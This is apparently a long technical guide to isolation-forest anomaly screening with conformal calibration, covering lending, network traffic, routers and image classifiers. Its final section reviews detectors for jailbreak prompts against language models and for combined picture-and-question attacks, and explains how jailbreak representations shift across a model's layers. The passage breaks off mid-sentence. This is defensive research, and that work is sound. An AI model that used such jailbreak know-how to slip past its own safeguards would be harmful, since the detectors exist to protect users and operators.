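In an example with ten requests and a target of 10%, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on. The five smallest p-values are 0.004, 0.012, 0.035, 0.038 and 0.21. The third is above its limit of 0.03, but the fourth is below its limit of 0.04, so the procedure flags the four requests with the smallest p-values.

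The limits rise because a longer list of flags can contain more mistakes without exceeding the target share. If the procedure flags k inputs, the cutoff is kα/m. At most m inputs are ordinary, and each has at most a kα/m chance of falling below a fixed cutoff at that level, so we would expect at most kα false alarms among the k flags. This is only the intuition, because the cutoff depends on the data.

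A complete proof must also account for the p-values all sharing one calibration set. If that set happens to contain few high scores, every p-value in the batch will be too small. Bates and colleagues proved that the kind of dependence this sharing creates between conformal p-values does not invalidate the procedure, so the false discovery rate stays at or below α on average.

Other procedures, such as Fisher's combination test, require independent p-values. Fisher's test adds up the logarithms of a batch's p-values to judge whether the batch contains any anomalies. A lender might want to use it on the forty unremarkable applications from one phone. But with a large calibration set and a batch three times its size, a test designed to raise false alarms 5% of the time would raise them 20.5% of the time because the p-values are dependent. Bates and colleagues give a corrected version.

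The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets. In a test on credit card transactions with a target false discovery rate of 10%, an isolation forest averaged 8.2%, but the rate exceeded 12.2% in about a tenth of the repetitions. With the stricter p-values, the rate exceeded in about a tenth of the repetitions fell to 9.9%, but the detection rate also fell, from 35% to 25%.

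The procedure needs the whole batch before it can flag anything, so it suits overnight review better than a check that has to give an applicant an answer in seconds. Hennhöfer and colleagues point out that other versions handle inputs that arrive one at a time. These tend to flag fewer inputs, because they process each one before the later p-values are available.

### How many calibration inputs a batch needs

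A conformal p-value can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1). With n = 999 calibration inputs, the minimum is 0.001, which an input gets if it scores higher than all of them. Even that can be too large for the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to flag anything.

For a batch of 10,000 requests and a target of 10%, the limit for the smallest p-value is 0.1/10,000, or 0.00001, which is a hundred times lower than the minimum possible p-value of 0.001. The limit for the kth smallest p-value reaches 0.001 only when k is 100, so at least 100 requests must outscore every calibration input before the procedure flags any.

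If 0.1% of the requests are anomalies, the batch contains about ten. About ten ordinary requests should also outscore the whole calibration set by chance. Even if the forest gives all ten anomalies the highest scores in the batch, only about twenty requests should outscore the calibration set, so the screen will almost certainly flag nothing.

Splitting the batch doesn't help, because the share of the batch that has to outscore every calibration input is 1/(α(n + 1)), which here is 1% for any batch size. To lower that share to 0.1%, the lender needs 9,999 calibration inputs, and it should use more because the forest will not rank every anomaly above every ordinary request. To be able to flag a single anomaly among 10,000 requests, the procedure needs 99,999 calibration inputs.

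A lender with 200,000 past applications has enough data to do this, but one with only 500 doesn't. The smaller lender can reuse its data with nonconform, a software library that Hennhöfer and colleagues describe. With ten-fold cross-validation, for example, the library fits ten forests, each on nine tenths of the data, and uses each forest to score the remaining tenth. Every application gets a score from a forest that wasn't trained on it, so the lender can use all 500 for calibration. The guarantees for these methods differ from the exact one for a single split, and some hold only approximately. The library can also smooth the calibration scores into a continuous curve, which allows arbitrarily small p-values but has no guarantee for a finite sample.

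### Anomalies in the calibration set

This all assumes that the calibration set contains only ordinary inputs. If the lender missed some frauds, a few will be in that set. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, found that such contamination usually makes the screen flag too few inputs. Hidden frauds tend to have high scores, so they rank near the top of the calibration set and raise the p-values of new frauds.

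They prove that for an ordinary input

false alarm rate ≤ α − (n₁/(n₀ + 1)) × (1 − α − F)

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of ordinary inputs and anomalies in the calibration set, and F is the expected share of those anomalies that score at or below the threshold. Suppose 20 of the 999 calibration applications are frauds, all of them score above the threshold, and the lender aims for a false alarm rate of 3%. F is then 0, and the bound is 0.03 − (20/980) × 0.97, or about 1%. The lender gets a third of the false alarms it was prepared to accept and misses frauds that a 3% threshold would have caught.

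Contamination raises the false alarm rate only if the hidden anomalies score above the threshold less often than the target share. Even then, the increase is small. In the worst case, when F is 1, the bound in the example rises from 3% to 3.06%.

Deleting the highest scores from the calibration set is no remedy, because, as with the reference data, it also removes honest people in rare circumstances. Bashari and colleagues instead propose having people label the highest-scored inputs and removing only the confirmed anomalies. They call this Label-Trim. The table gives their average results on six image datasets with 3% contamination and a target of 1%. (The detector was a different one, which works on features from a neural network.)

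| Calibration set | False alarm rate | Detection rate, relative to no cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 0.5% | 1.00 |
| Highest 3% of scores deleted | 2.7% | 2.79 |
| 50 highest scores labelled, confirmed anomalies removed | 1.0% | 1.52 |
| All anomalies removed | 1.0% | 1.55 |
| 50 random inputs labelled, only the ordinary ones kept | 0% | 0 |

Deleting the highest scores gave the best detection rate only because it lowered the threshold, which pushed the false alarm rate to nearly three times the target. Labelling 50 random inputs produced a clean calibration set, but it was too small to use because the smallest p-value it could give was about 0.02.

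They also tested isolation forests with scikit-learn's default settings on Shuttle, a public dataset often used to test anomaly detectors. With 3% contamination and a target of 2%, labelling 40 to 50 inputs gave almost the same detection rate as removing every anomaly. The benefit shrank at higher contamination, partly because anomalies in the fitting data had weakened the forest, so fewer of the labelled inputs turned out to be anomalies.

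To use Label-Trim, the lender would review the 50 highest-scored calibration applications. The theorem behind it allows at most α(n + 1) labels, so 50 labels at a 1% target require at least 4,999 calibration applications. In the Shuttle tests, the false alarm rate stayed within its target even with more labels than the theorem allows.

### Fitting and calibrating on the same data

Splitting the reference data wastes some of it. *Full conformal novelty detection* (Lee, Popov and Ren, 2026) avoids the split by fitting the detector on all the reference data and the new batch together, then comparing each new input with every reference input. This is fair because the fitting treats new and reference inputs alike, so an ordinary new input is still equally likely to take any place in the ranking.

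In the simplest version of Lee and colleagues' method, one forest scores the whole batch, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still controls the false discovery rate. They also allow a separate forest for each new input, with the software choosing among several detectors. The p-values can then depend on one another in ways that stop the procedure from reliably controlling that rate, so they use e-values instead. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 when the input is ordinary, so a high value is evidence of an anomaly. For a batch of m inputs, their basic rule finds the largest k for which k inputs have e-values of at least m/(αk), and flags those k. This keeps the false discovery rate at or below α however the e-values depend on one another.

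On simulated data with 150 reference points, 50 features and a target of 10%, the one-forest version detected more anomalies than split calibration at every level of difficulty. The resolution limit may be one reason. If half the reference points are used for calibration, about 13% of the batch has to outscore all of them before the procedure flags anything. With all 150 points, the figure is under 7%. This difference mattered a great deal because the simulated batches contained 20% or 40% anomalies.

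Few screens face traffic like that, and neither method could reach the payment company's 0.1% with 150 reference points. The method also requires a new forest for every batch. It is most useful to someone who has a few hundred trusted examples and can wait for results. The lender, with its 200,000 applications, would gain little from it.

### Detection rates at a controlled error rate

A valid threshold limits mistakes, but it can't make a weak score detect anything. Bates and colleagues ran isolation forests and a neighbour-based detector on seven public datasets, with conformal p-values and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at a 10% target. These are the averages:

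| Dataset | Forest: false discovery rate | Forest: detection rate | Neighbour-based: detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 8.6% | 97.2% | 99.8% |
| KDDCup99 | 8.6% | 56.2% | 0.8% |
| Credit card | 8.2% | 35.1% | 0.0% |
| Digits | 5.1% | 6.2% | 20.2% |
| Mammography | 6.1% | 4.5% | 0.7% |
| Cover | 1.4% | 0.2% | 97.0% |
| ALOI | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The forest met the target on every dataset, but it detected more than half of the anomalies on only two. Its false discovery rates were lowest on Cover and ALOI because it flagged almost nothing there. Its failure on Cover can't be due to too few calibration inputs, since the neighbour-based detector found 97% of the anomalies in that dataset.

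Cover appears to be a version of the ForestCover data, on which the plain forest reached an AUROC of 0.851 in one of Cortes's comparisons. A forest with an AUROC that high can still miss nearly all anomalies. If most anomalies score higher than 85% of ordinary inputs but lower than the top 1%, the screen will miss them.

Bates and colleagues also tested whether the detectors could identify batches that contained anomalies, which is easier because weak evidence can add up. They used a variant of the procedure that estimates how many batches are ordinary and relaxes the limits accordingly. With a target false discovery rate of 10%, the forest's actual rate was 7% on ALOI and 8% on Cover. It detected 0.1% of the anomalous batches on ALOI and 18.4% on Cover, where the local outlier factor detected all of them. On the credit card data, the forest detected 98.1% and the local outlier factor 6.2%,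 so neither detector is the safer choice in general.

With nonconform, fitting a forest, calibrating it and applying the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure takes a few lines of code. Hennhöfer and colleagues demonstrate this on Shuttle with 1,000 calibration inputs and a target false discovery rate of 20%, and report an actual rate of 18% and a detection rate of 99%. The forest also did best on Shuttle in the table, so this result confirms that the software works but is weak evidence of how well it would do on harder data.

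The library can calibrate a forest that is already in use if the lender has ordinary applications that it did not use to fit the forest. It is incompatible with some detectors, such as the PyOD library's version of ECOD. That version's scoring rule is not fixed after fitting, so the calibration scores and the new scores are not comparable.

Before deploying the screen, the lender can test the threshold on known frauds that it kept out of both the reference data and the calibration set. If the screen catches 3% of them at a false alarm rate of 1%, a lower threshold will mostly add false alarms, and the lender would do better to change the features or the detector.

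## Screening inputs to classifiers and other predictive models

The lender's forest examines numbers that software computes from an application before the loan model runs. It could instead examine numbers from inside the model, or the model's output. The choice affects which anomalies the forest can isolate, how long applicants wait, and how much access to the model the lender needs.

### Three sources of features

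Features of the raw request can include facts that the loan model never receives, such as the number of applications from one device. The forest can run before the model, so a blocked request uses almost no computation. However, somebody has to design the features, which is manageable for a loan form but hard for a photograph, because a random cut on the brightness of one pixel gives almost no information about what the picture shows.

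A neural network turns an input into a series of lists of numbers. The last list before the answer, called the penultimate layer, summarises the information the network uses for its task. An isolation forest can use that list or an embedding from a separate network. The penultimate layer is available only after most of the model's computation, and a company that rents a model over the internet usually can't read it. A separate network avoids the access problem but adds running time.

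Output probabilities are the easiest to obtain, but they omit much of the information about the input. *CORE* (2026) explains why. A classifier multiplies its internal features z by a matrix W to get one score per class, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Any part of z that W multiplies to zero has no effect on the probabilities. Suppose a model has two internal numbers and its logits depend only on the first. Inputs that produce (3, 0) and (3, 50) then get identical probabilities, even if the second number never exceeded 5 in training. A forest trained on the internal numbers could isolate the second input, whereas one trained on the probabilities would give both inputs the same score.

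| Source | What the operator needs | When the forest can run | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw request | Well-designed features | Before the model | Odd content that no feature measures |
| Internal representation | Access to hidden layers, or a separate network | After most of the computation | Differences the network has learned to ignore |
| Output probabilities | The full list of probabilities | After the model | Unfamiliar inputs that get a familiar answer |

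### Raw features: network traffic on a small computer

*A Feature-Rich Embedded NIDS with eBPF/XDP* (Wu, Koshovyi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that runs an isolation forest on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, to detect denial-of-service attacks, which flood a network with traffic. The software groups packets into short time windows and calculates 80 features, such as duration and packet count, for each flow of packets between two endpoints. It then averages each feature across the flows in a window, so the forest receives 80 numbers per window.

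Researchers replayed a public dataset of synthetic attacks, CIC-DDoS2019, over a real network connection. The system warms up on 75 windows of harmless traffic, then updates the forest on windows it judges harmless. They used 200 trees, 128 windows per tree and an "anomaly fraction" of 0.2, which sets the threshold. The number of trees and the sample size made little difference in their parameter search, but every combination with a fraction of 0.2 beat every combination with a lower one.

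The table compares the forest with an older statistical detector on 1,533 windows. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Average time per window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical baseline | 1.000 | 0.396 | 0.568 | 0.35 ms |
| Isolation forest | 0.996 | 0.936 | 0.965 | 9.9 ms |

An F1 of 0.965 is lower than the roughly 0.99 that a program would have scored by flagging every window, because the baseline's accuracy and recall together imply that about 98.6% of the windows contained attacks. About 21 windows were ordinary, and the forest's figures imply that it flagged around five of them. A false alarm rate near one in four would be too high for use on a network that is not under attack most of the time. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that they tuned and tested the forest on the same dataset.

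Using all 80 features added little here. In the offline search, a forest that used only the number of packets per window reached an F1 of 0.929, against 0.932 for the full set. This is probably because most of the attacks are floods, which raise the packet count. The result is a reason to test one or two obvious features before building a long list.

The timings are more useful. The average of 9.9 milliseconds per window includes calculating the features but not waiting for the window to fill, and one window in a hundred took more than 42 milliseconds. Moving the forest into a separate program that the main one calls directly raised the average to 12.2 milliseconds. Sending the data through Kafka, a message queue, raised the average to 44.4 milliseconds and lowered recall to 0.841, even though the forest was the same. Wu and colleagues suspect that the queue changed the order in which the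 forest scored windows and learned from them, but they did not test this. The lower recall would be a problem for a lender, though the 44-millisecond delay would not.

### Internal representations: a home router

*Improving Router Security using BERT* uses two separate language models to turn raw event logs into usable embeddings. The models read system calls (requests that programs make to the operating system) in windows of 500 and network packets in windows of 100. Each model learned to give neighbouring windows similar embeddings and distant windows different ones. To make this task harder, the researchers randomly replaced some items in the distant windows.

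They recorded 75 minutes of harmless activity on one router with six connected devices, and trained on a million system calls and 1.4 million packets from that recording. They fitted scikit-learn's forest on the embeddings for packets and on the similarities between pairs of embeddings for system calls. They then ran eight scripted malicious programs for five minutes each. Four of these used the network, and the table gives the share of their windows that each forest flagged at a contamination setting of 0.005. The window counts follow from the number of packets each program sent.

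| Program | Full packet windows | System-call forest | Packet forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads code | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| Looks for passwords and tries other machines | 14 | 100% | 100% |
| Combines several attacks | 12 | 57% | 100% |
| Sends data out slowly | 242 | 0% | 100% |

The first 100% is based on a single window. The packet results also depend heavily on the share of items replaced in training. They come from a model trained with 10% replaced. With none or 20% replaced, the packet forest caught 0% of the windows from three of the four programs. The researchers compared these replacement rates on the same malicious programs used for the reported results, so 10% was chosen with hindsight.

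That test also scored only the activity of the malicious programs, which a real router can't separate from everything else. The researchers therefore built a live version that scores the mixed stream and smooths the scores. Each smoothed score is α times the new score plus (1 − α) times the previous smoothed score, so a brief harmless burst has less effect. A small model fitted on both harmless and malicious samples sets α, so the live system still needs some labels.

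They ran each program ten times. At the 0.005 setting, the live detector caught five of the eight programs every time, the combined attack six times, the downloader three times and the slow data thief never. The actual false alarm rate was 0.11%. At 0.015, it caught all eight programs in every run, on average within 0.14 seconds, with a false alarm rate of 1.67%. The router made about 2.8 million system calls, or 5,600 windows, in one harmless 15-minute recording. If the live detector uses windows of the same length, a 1.67% rate means about six false alarms a minute.

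### Internal representations: image classifiers

A forest can also use the hidden layers of the model it protects, usually to catch inputs from classes the model never learned. *DIsoN* (2025), a paper on medical images, notes that a vendor often can't ship the training data with the model. This is less of a problem for a forest, since the vendor can ship the fitted trees instead.

The evidence for this use is mixed. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Skin Lesion Images with Deep Isolation Forest*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier on seven of eight types of skin lesion, withholding each type in turn. They fitted one forest of 200 trees per known class on features from the last convolutional layer, and scored each image by the class in which it looked most ordinary. The forests' average AUROC was 0.714, compared with 0.577 for the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how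 far an input lies from a class average relative to the spread of the data. But with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar lesions, the forests caught only 20% of the unfamiliar ones, too few for a clinic to rely on.

On everyday photographs, the same design did much worse. Garrepalli (2022), in *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, trained classifiers on some of the classes in two public image collections and tested whether various scores could pick out the rest. These are the AUROCs:

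| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| One forest per class, on the penultimate layer | 0.593 | 0.510 |
| Largest logit | 0.776 | 0.717 |
| Supervised detector, on the penultimate layer | 0.905 | 0.789 |

The supervised detector was trained on labelled examples of the "unknown" classes, so it could not be used in practice to detect classes that are really unknown. Garrepalli included it to measure how much information the layer holds. Its results show that the layer held information the forest failed to extract. A likely reason is that the layer has 512 features, many of them probably irrelevant to a given image. A single number from the model's output did better than the forest and needs no fitting.

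Detectors designed for neural networks have improved since Li and colleagues made their comparison. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) rescales every feature vector to the same length before measuring the Mahalanobis distance, and reports that this consistently helps. Li and colleagues' forest beat the older version, so their result doesn't show that a forest would beat the new one. These detectors also have weaknesses. According to *CORE*, estimates of the data's spread break down when there are many features, and nearest-neighbour methods suffer from "hubs", points that are neighbours of many others and make unfamiliar inputs look close to familiar ones.

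### Output probabilities: detecting unknown classes

Diers and Pigorsch (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods*, tested how well an isolation forest could flag unusual inputs using only a classifier's output. They trained image classifiers on five datasets, ran each on held-out validation images, and fitted a forest to the output probabilities using scikit-learn's default settings. They then tested each forest on images from six other datasets. The method requires no changes to the classifier and little extra computation.

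They compared the forest with a confidence baseline, which flags an image when the classifier's highest predicted probability is low, and with gradient boosting, a supervised method. They trained the supervised detector using food photographs as examples of unfamiliar images, and none of the test images came from that collection. The table gives average AUROCs.

| Classifier's task | Classes | Confidence baseline | Isolation forest | Supervised detector |
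|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 2 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Cassava leaf diseases | 5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Car models | 196 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Average | | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

On average, the forest ranked images no better than the highest probability did. Its share of wrong decisions was slightly lower, at 26% against 30%, and the supervised detector's was 14%. The 14% figure somewhat overstates the supervised detector's performance, because it made fewer wrong decisions than the baseline only on the cassava and car datasets, two of the five tested.

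The forest's failure on CIFAR-100 makes sense given how the trees work. A path with eight cuts, each on one of 100 probabilities, includes the predicted class only about 8% of the time, whereas the baseline always uses the highest probability. This can't be the full explanation, because the forest beat the baseline on a task with 196 car models. The classifier was wrong about a third of the time on that task, so its confidence was unreliable. The forest might work better with a few summary values, such as the two highest probabilities, than with the whole list.

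I don't expect the method to help the lender. The loan model outputs one number, the probability of default. If ordinary applicants score anywhere from 2% to 20%, an application unlike any in the training data could score 7% and look normal.

### A forest as the first filter

A weak detector can still be useful if something better checks what it flags. *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* describes such a system at the security company CrowdStrike, which wanted to find people misusing its products. An isolation forest discards some events, the rest get a risk score, and the riskiest go to investigators.

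CrowdStrike calculates the risk score with a weighted formula rather than a trained classifier because it had only 28 confirmed historical cases to learn from. Experts ranked signs of abuse from "somewhat good" to "extremely bad". The formula combines these rankings with the anomaly score A into a number N between 0 and 1, then divides N by 1 + w(1 − A), where w is a weight. For example, if w = 1 and N = 0.6, an anomaly score of 0.8 gives a final score of 0.5, and an anomaly score of 0.5 gives 0.4. The experts' rankings help separate abuse from rare but harmless events, such as the use of an uncommon corporate VPN.

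To decide how many events the forest should pass on, the team plotted recall against the share of events passed. This gave the figures mentioned earlier (100% recall when passing 20% of events, and 40% when passing 2.5% or less). Recall matters more than precision at this stage because later checks can remove a false alarm but can't recover an event the filter has discarded. The whole system's recall is the filter's recall multiplied by the share of the remaining anomalies that the later checks catch.

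Suppose the payment company from the earlier example, with 1,000 anomalies among a million daily requests, has a check that costs 1p per request and catches 90% of the anomalies it receives. If its filter had the same recall as CrowdStrike's, the results would be:

| Share passed on | Filter's recall | Daily cost of checks | Anomalies caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no filter) | 100% | £10,000 | 900 |
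| 20% | 100% | £2,000 | 900 |
| 2.5% | 40% | £250 | 360 |

Going from 20% to 2.5% saves £1,750 and lets another 540 anomalies through. At £2,000 each, they cost more than £1 million.

On the historical data, CrowdStrike's full system caught 11 of the 28 cases, and the older rules caught one. If the filter passed on only 2.5% of events, its 40% recall would account for nearly all of the misses, but if it passed on 20%, the later stages missed those cases. The team tuned the risk weights on the same cases, so the live trial is better evidence. Over the trial's five months, 23 of the 173 system alerts that investigators reviewed were genuine (13.3%), compared with 71 of 1,925 from the rules (3.7%). The rules had missed 19 of the 23 genuine cases the system flagged.

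A live trial doesn't show which anomalies the filter discarded, and spot checks rarely will. If 50 anomalies remain among 800,000 discarded requests, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 6% chance of containing one or more. The operator therefore has to estimate recall from known cases, and 28 cases give only a rough estimate.

Other two-stage systems offer ways to set the filter's threshold. *A Hybrid Two-Stage Machine Learning Pipeline for Fault Detection and Classification* (2026) uses a forest, fitted only on normal measurements, as part of the first stage of a system for power lines. Its designers set a minimum recall, chose the threshold with the highest precision among those that met this minimum on held-out data, and then froze it. *Operational early warning of thunderstorm-driven power outages from open data* (2025) uses a simpler classifier as its first stage, but its advice applies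 equally to a forest. It recommends reporting the share passed on together with recall, and showing what happens when the threshold moves slightly.

*Semi-Supervised Supply Chain Fraud Detection with Unsupervised Pre-Filtering* (2025) set contamination to 5%, although only 1.5% of transactions were fraudulent, to catch borderline cases. This is a sensible way to favour recall, but the reported recall is puzzling because it was 0.524 for the forest alone and 0.782 for the complete system. A system can't catch more fraud than its filter passes on, so either the forest used a different threshold when tested alone or the later stage also received transactions that the forest had not flagged.

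### Blocking or routing

A screen that blocks acts on the forest's judgment alone. One that routes sends flagged inputs to a costlier check, which may be a person, a larger model or a request for more documents. Suppose a fraction q of the flags are correct. Blocking every flagged input costs (1 − q)B per flag, where B is the cost of turning away an ordinary customer. Routing costs c + qmL, where c is the price of the check, m is the share of anomalies that it wrongly clears, and L is the loss from each of those. (This leaves out ordinary customers whom the check wrongly rejects.)

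With B = £50, c = £5, m = 10%, L = £2,000 and the payment company's precision of 7.4%, blocking costs about £46 per flag and routing about £20. The two costs are equal at a precision of 18%, and blocking is cheaper above that. Few of the forests described so far would reach 18% in traffic where one input in a thousand is anomalous, so routing should usually be the default.

Blocking makes more sense when merely handling the input does the damage. In a flood of traffic, carefully rechecking every packet would help the attacker, so Wu and colleagues block at the lowest level of the operating system. When a source sends more traffic than a limit derived from the forest, the system adds its address to a list and drops its packets before allocating memory for them. The blocks are permanent, so an innocent customer whose traffic exceeds the limit once stays locked out. The researchers leave time-limited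 blocks to future work.

Blocking also prevents the operator from learning whether the flag was right. CrowdStrike's investigators noticed that certain features kept producing false alarms, and the team changed those features and the experts' rankings. A blocked request produces no such feedback unless the sender complains. If the risk is acceptable, an operator that has to block can let a small random share of the flagged inputs through to the more intensive check and use the results to measure how often the forest's flags are wrong.

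## Screening prompts and agent messages

Suppose the lender adds a chatbot that answers questions about loans and wants to screen the messages people send to it. A message has no numeric fields like income or device count, so software has to turn it into numbers before a forest can score it. Isolation forests work poorly on embeddings, even though these are the obvious choice and a language model can produce one for any text.

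### Why embeddings are hard for a forest

An embedding contains hundreds or thousands of numbers, few of which mean much on their own. Changing the subject from mortgages to malware shifts many of them slightly, but an isolation forest compares only one number at a time with a cut point.

When a default forest of 100 trees scores an embedding of 1,536 numbers, the message passes at most eight cuts in each tree, or 800 in all. Some cuts fall on the same number, so the score depends on only about 620 of the 1,536 numbers. If a message is unusual in only one number, there is a 59% chance that none of the 800 cuts will fall on it.

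A forest also makes poor use of small differences spread over the whole embedding. Suppose the numbers in ordinary messages are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1, and an unusual message varies in the same way but has an extra 0.3 added to every number. On any single number, the unusual message is further from the average than an ordinary one only 51% of the time. A detector that adds up the squared distances over all 1,536 numbers would rank the unusual message higher about 95% of the time. A forest also adds up weak evidence, but it takes at most eight pieces from each tree, and a cut at a random place captures only part of the information in a number. The numbers in real embeddings are correlated, so adding up squared distances would usually have a smaller advantage than in this example.

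The Extended Isolation Forest, which gives every cut a random slope, doesn't solve the problem. A sloping cut can combine all the numbers, but with random weights, so most of the small differences cancel out. In the example, the unusual message typically differs by about 0.3 standard deviations along a sloping cut's direction, the same as on a single number.

### Detectors that use the whole embedding

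*Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2026) compared anomaly detectors on embeddings of news, social media posts and scientific publications. It defines a text anomaly as a text that breaks the pattern of its collection, such as spam among ordinary emails or an abusive review among film reviews.

Xiao and Fan made 33 embeddings of each dataset. The language models ranged from GloVe, which gives a word the same numbers in every context, to versions of Llama, Mistral and OpenAI's embedding models. Most of these produce a separate list of numbers for each token, which is a word or part of a word. The lists must then be reduced to one, a step called pooling. They tried the average, a weighted average, and the final token's list alone. Pooling can hide an anomaly. If one sentence in a twenty-sentence message is strange, a plain average reduces its effect to about a twentieth.

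Detection depended strongly on the quality of the embedding. With embeddings from large language models, detectors based on deep learning did no better than simpler ones such as k-NN and the one-class SVM. This is only weak support for the forest, because k-NN and the one-class SVM, unlike the forest, use every number in the embedding for each comparison. The forest's narrow lead over k-NN on ADBench came from ordinary tables, most of which have far fewer columns. For raw embeddings, the lender should try k-NN first.

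Xiao and Fan also found that their tables of results were close to low-rank, meaning that a few patterns account for most of the figures. In the simplest case, each row of a table is a multiple of the others. If one embedding scores 0.90 and 0.60 on two datasets and another scores 0.75 on the first, its predicted score on the second is 0.50. The lender could therefore test a few combinations of embedding and detector and estimate the rest, although even those tests require labelled anomalies.

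Without labels, choosing an embedding is difficult. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Perspective*, point out that no embedding model does best on every dataset, and that it's hard to know in advance which detector will suit a given embedding. Their method, MCA², uses several embeddings at once. For each one, it trains an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. The training texts are all ordinary, so a large reconstruction error suggests an anomaly.

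MCA² also checks whether the embeddings are consistent with one another. Training makes the compressed versions of the same text match one another more closely than they match those of other texts. A new text whose versions match poorly gets a higher anomaly score. Another small network sets the weight of each embedding for each text.

Liu, Yan and colleagues report better detection than strong baselines on ten datasets. Training the small network to minimise the weighted training error on ordinary texts is questionable, though, because it favours whichever embedding has the lowest error, and anomalies may not stand out in that embedding. The method also has to run several embedding models on every message, and it does not use an isolation forest.

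### Ranks across a model's layers

An isolation forest is more useful for text if other software first reduces the text to a few informative numbers. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to detect jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a language model answer a request it would otherwise refuse.

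A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers, each of which produces a new internal representation. The detector, MTK, measures whether a prompt's representation is closer to those of harmless or malicious prompts at each layer:

1. Collect 800 harmless and 800 openly malicious prompts as references, and record their representations at every layer.
2. Run the new prompt through the model, and take the representation of its last token at each layer.
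3. At each layer, sort the 1,600 references by their distance from the new prompt.
4. Find the ten nearest harmless references, and average their places in the sorted list.

If the ten nearest references are all harmless, they hold places 1 to 10 and the average is 5.5. If 40 malicious references are nearer than any harmless one, the harmless references hold places 41 to 50 and the average is 45.5. A model with 32 layers gives 32 of these averages, called rank features.

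Harmless prompts tend to have low ranks across layers. A jailbreak contains a malicious request and material meant to get it past the model's safeguards. Zhang and colleagues found that its representation often lies near the malicious references in some layers and moves towards the harmless ones in later layers. The forest is fitted only on the ranks of harmless prompts, so it needs no examples of jailbreaks. But the rank features still need labels, because they rely on 800 references labelled as malicious.

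These features suit random cuts much better than an embedding does. A suspicious prompt has unusually high values, which are easy to cut off, and it may have them in several layers. If 10 of the 32 ranks are unusual, a path with eight cuts has about a 95% chance of using at least one of them.

The threshold comes from a target false alarm rate and the scores of harmless prompts, as with the lender's calibration set. Zhang and colleagues used 200 harmless prompts to set it in one set of tests. With so few, the actual false alarm rate has a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points around the target, even if future prompts resemble the calibration prompts.

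They tested MTK against seven other detectors, using four language models and ten kinds of jailbreak. The table gives MTK's average AUROC over all ten kinds and the best average among the other detectors.

| Language model | MTK | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.940 | 0.848 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.944 | 0.837 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.953 | 0.848 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.923 | 0.895 |

MTK had the best result in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and attack. All four models are small and date from 2023 or 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how the ranks would behave in the much larger models now in use.

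Detection rates at specific false alarm rates are more useful for planning a screen. The next table gives them for one kind of jailbreak. The last column shows what share of flags would be correct if one prompt in a thousand were a jailbreak.

| False alarm rate | Detection rate | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 19% | 16% |
| 1% | 74% | 7% |
| 2.5% | 90% | 3% |
| 5% | 93% | 2% |
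| 10% | 95% | 1% |

Zhang and colleagues report a precision of 99% at a false alarm rate of 1%, but their test data contained equal numbers of harmless and jailbreak prompts. If jailbreaks are as rare as assumed in the table, MTK would work better for choosing which prompts to check more carefully than for deciding which ones to refuse.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much the forest contributes by replacing it with two other detectors and keeping the rank features. On three kinds of jailbreak against Llama 2, the average AUROC was 0.938 with the forest, 0.878 with a one-class SVM and 0.814 with a detector based on principal component analysis, which looks for departures from the main directions of variation in the data. The best of the seven competing detectors averaged 0.886 on the same three kinds, about the same as the rank features with a one-class SVM, so the method's lead over its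 competitors came from the forest.

Part of that lead may come from tuning. MTK's default settings, including 800 references of each type and 512 prompts per tree, also did best in Zhang and colleagues' tests of different settings. With 200 references of each type, the forest's average fell to 0.838, and with 1,600 it was 0.906. If they chose the defaults after seeing these results, the comparison favours the forest.

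MTK also rarely flagged harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a shopkeeper's question about how to spot shoplifters. At a threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary prompts, it flagged 2% of these, while one competing detector flagged 55%. But 200 of MTK's harmless references came from the same public collection as these test prompts, which gave it an advantage. When the competitors' training data included similar prompts, most competitors raised fewer false alarms, but they usually caught fewer jailbreaks too. One competitor's detection rate fell from 73% to 41%.

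The malicious prompts overlapped in a similar way, because some of the references came from the collection that Zhang and colleagues used to build the jailbreaks. The overlap probably doesn't explain the results. When all the malicious references came from that collection, the AUROC was between 0.879 and 0.894, depending on the harmless references. With malicious references from a different collection, it ranged from 0.818 to 0.929.

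MTK needs access to the model's hidden layers, so a lender that rents its chatbot would probably have to run a small open model alongside it to calculate the ranks. The ranks would describe how the small model processes a prompt, and a jailbreak that works on one model may fail on the other.

### Four numbers for a picture and a question

Some chatbots accept a picture along with a question, and an attack can use the two together even when each looks innocent alone. Yeon, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition*, designed a detector for such attacks called FlowGuard. It runs the model on the question alone, on the picture with a neutral request to describe it, and on both together. Each run gives a probability distribution for the first token of the answer. With Pₜ for the question, Pᵥ for the picture and Pₘ for the two together, FlowGuard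 calculates four numbers, which form a flow vector:

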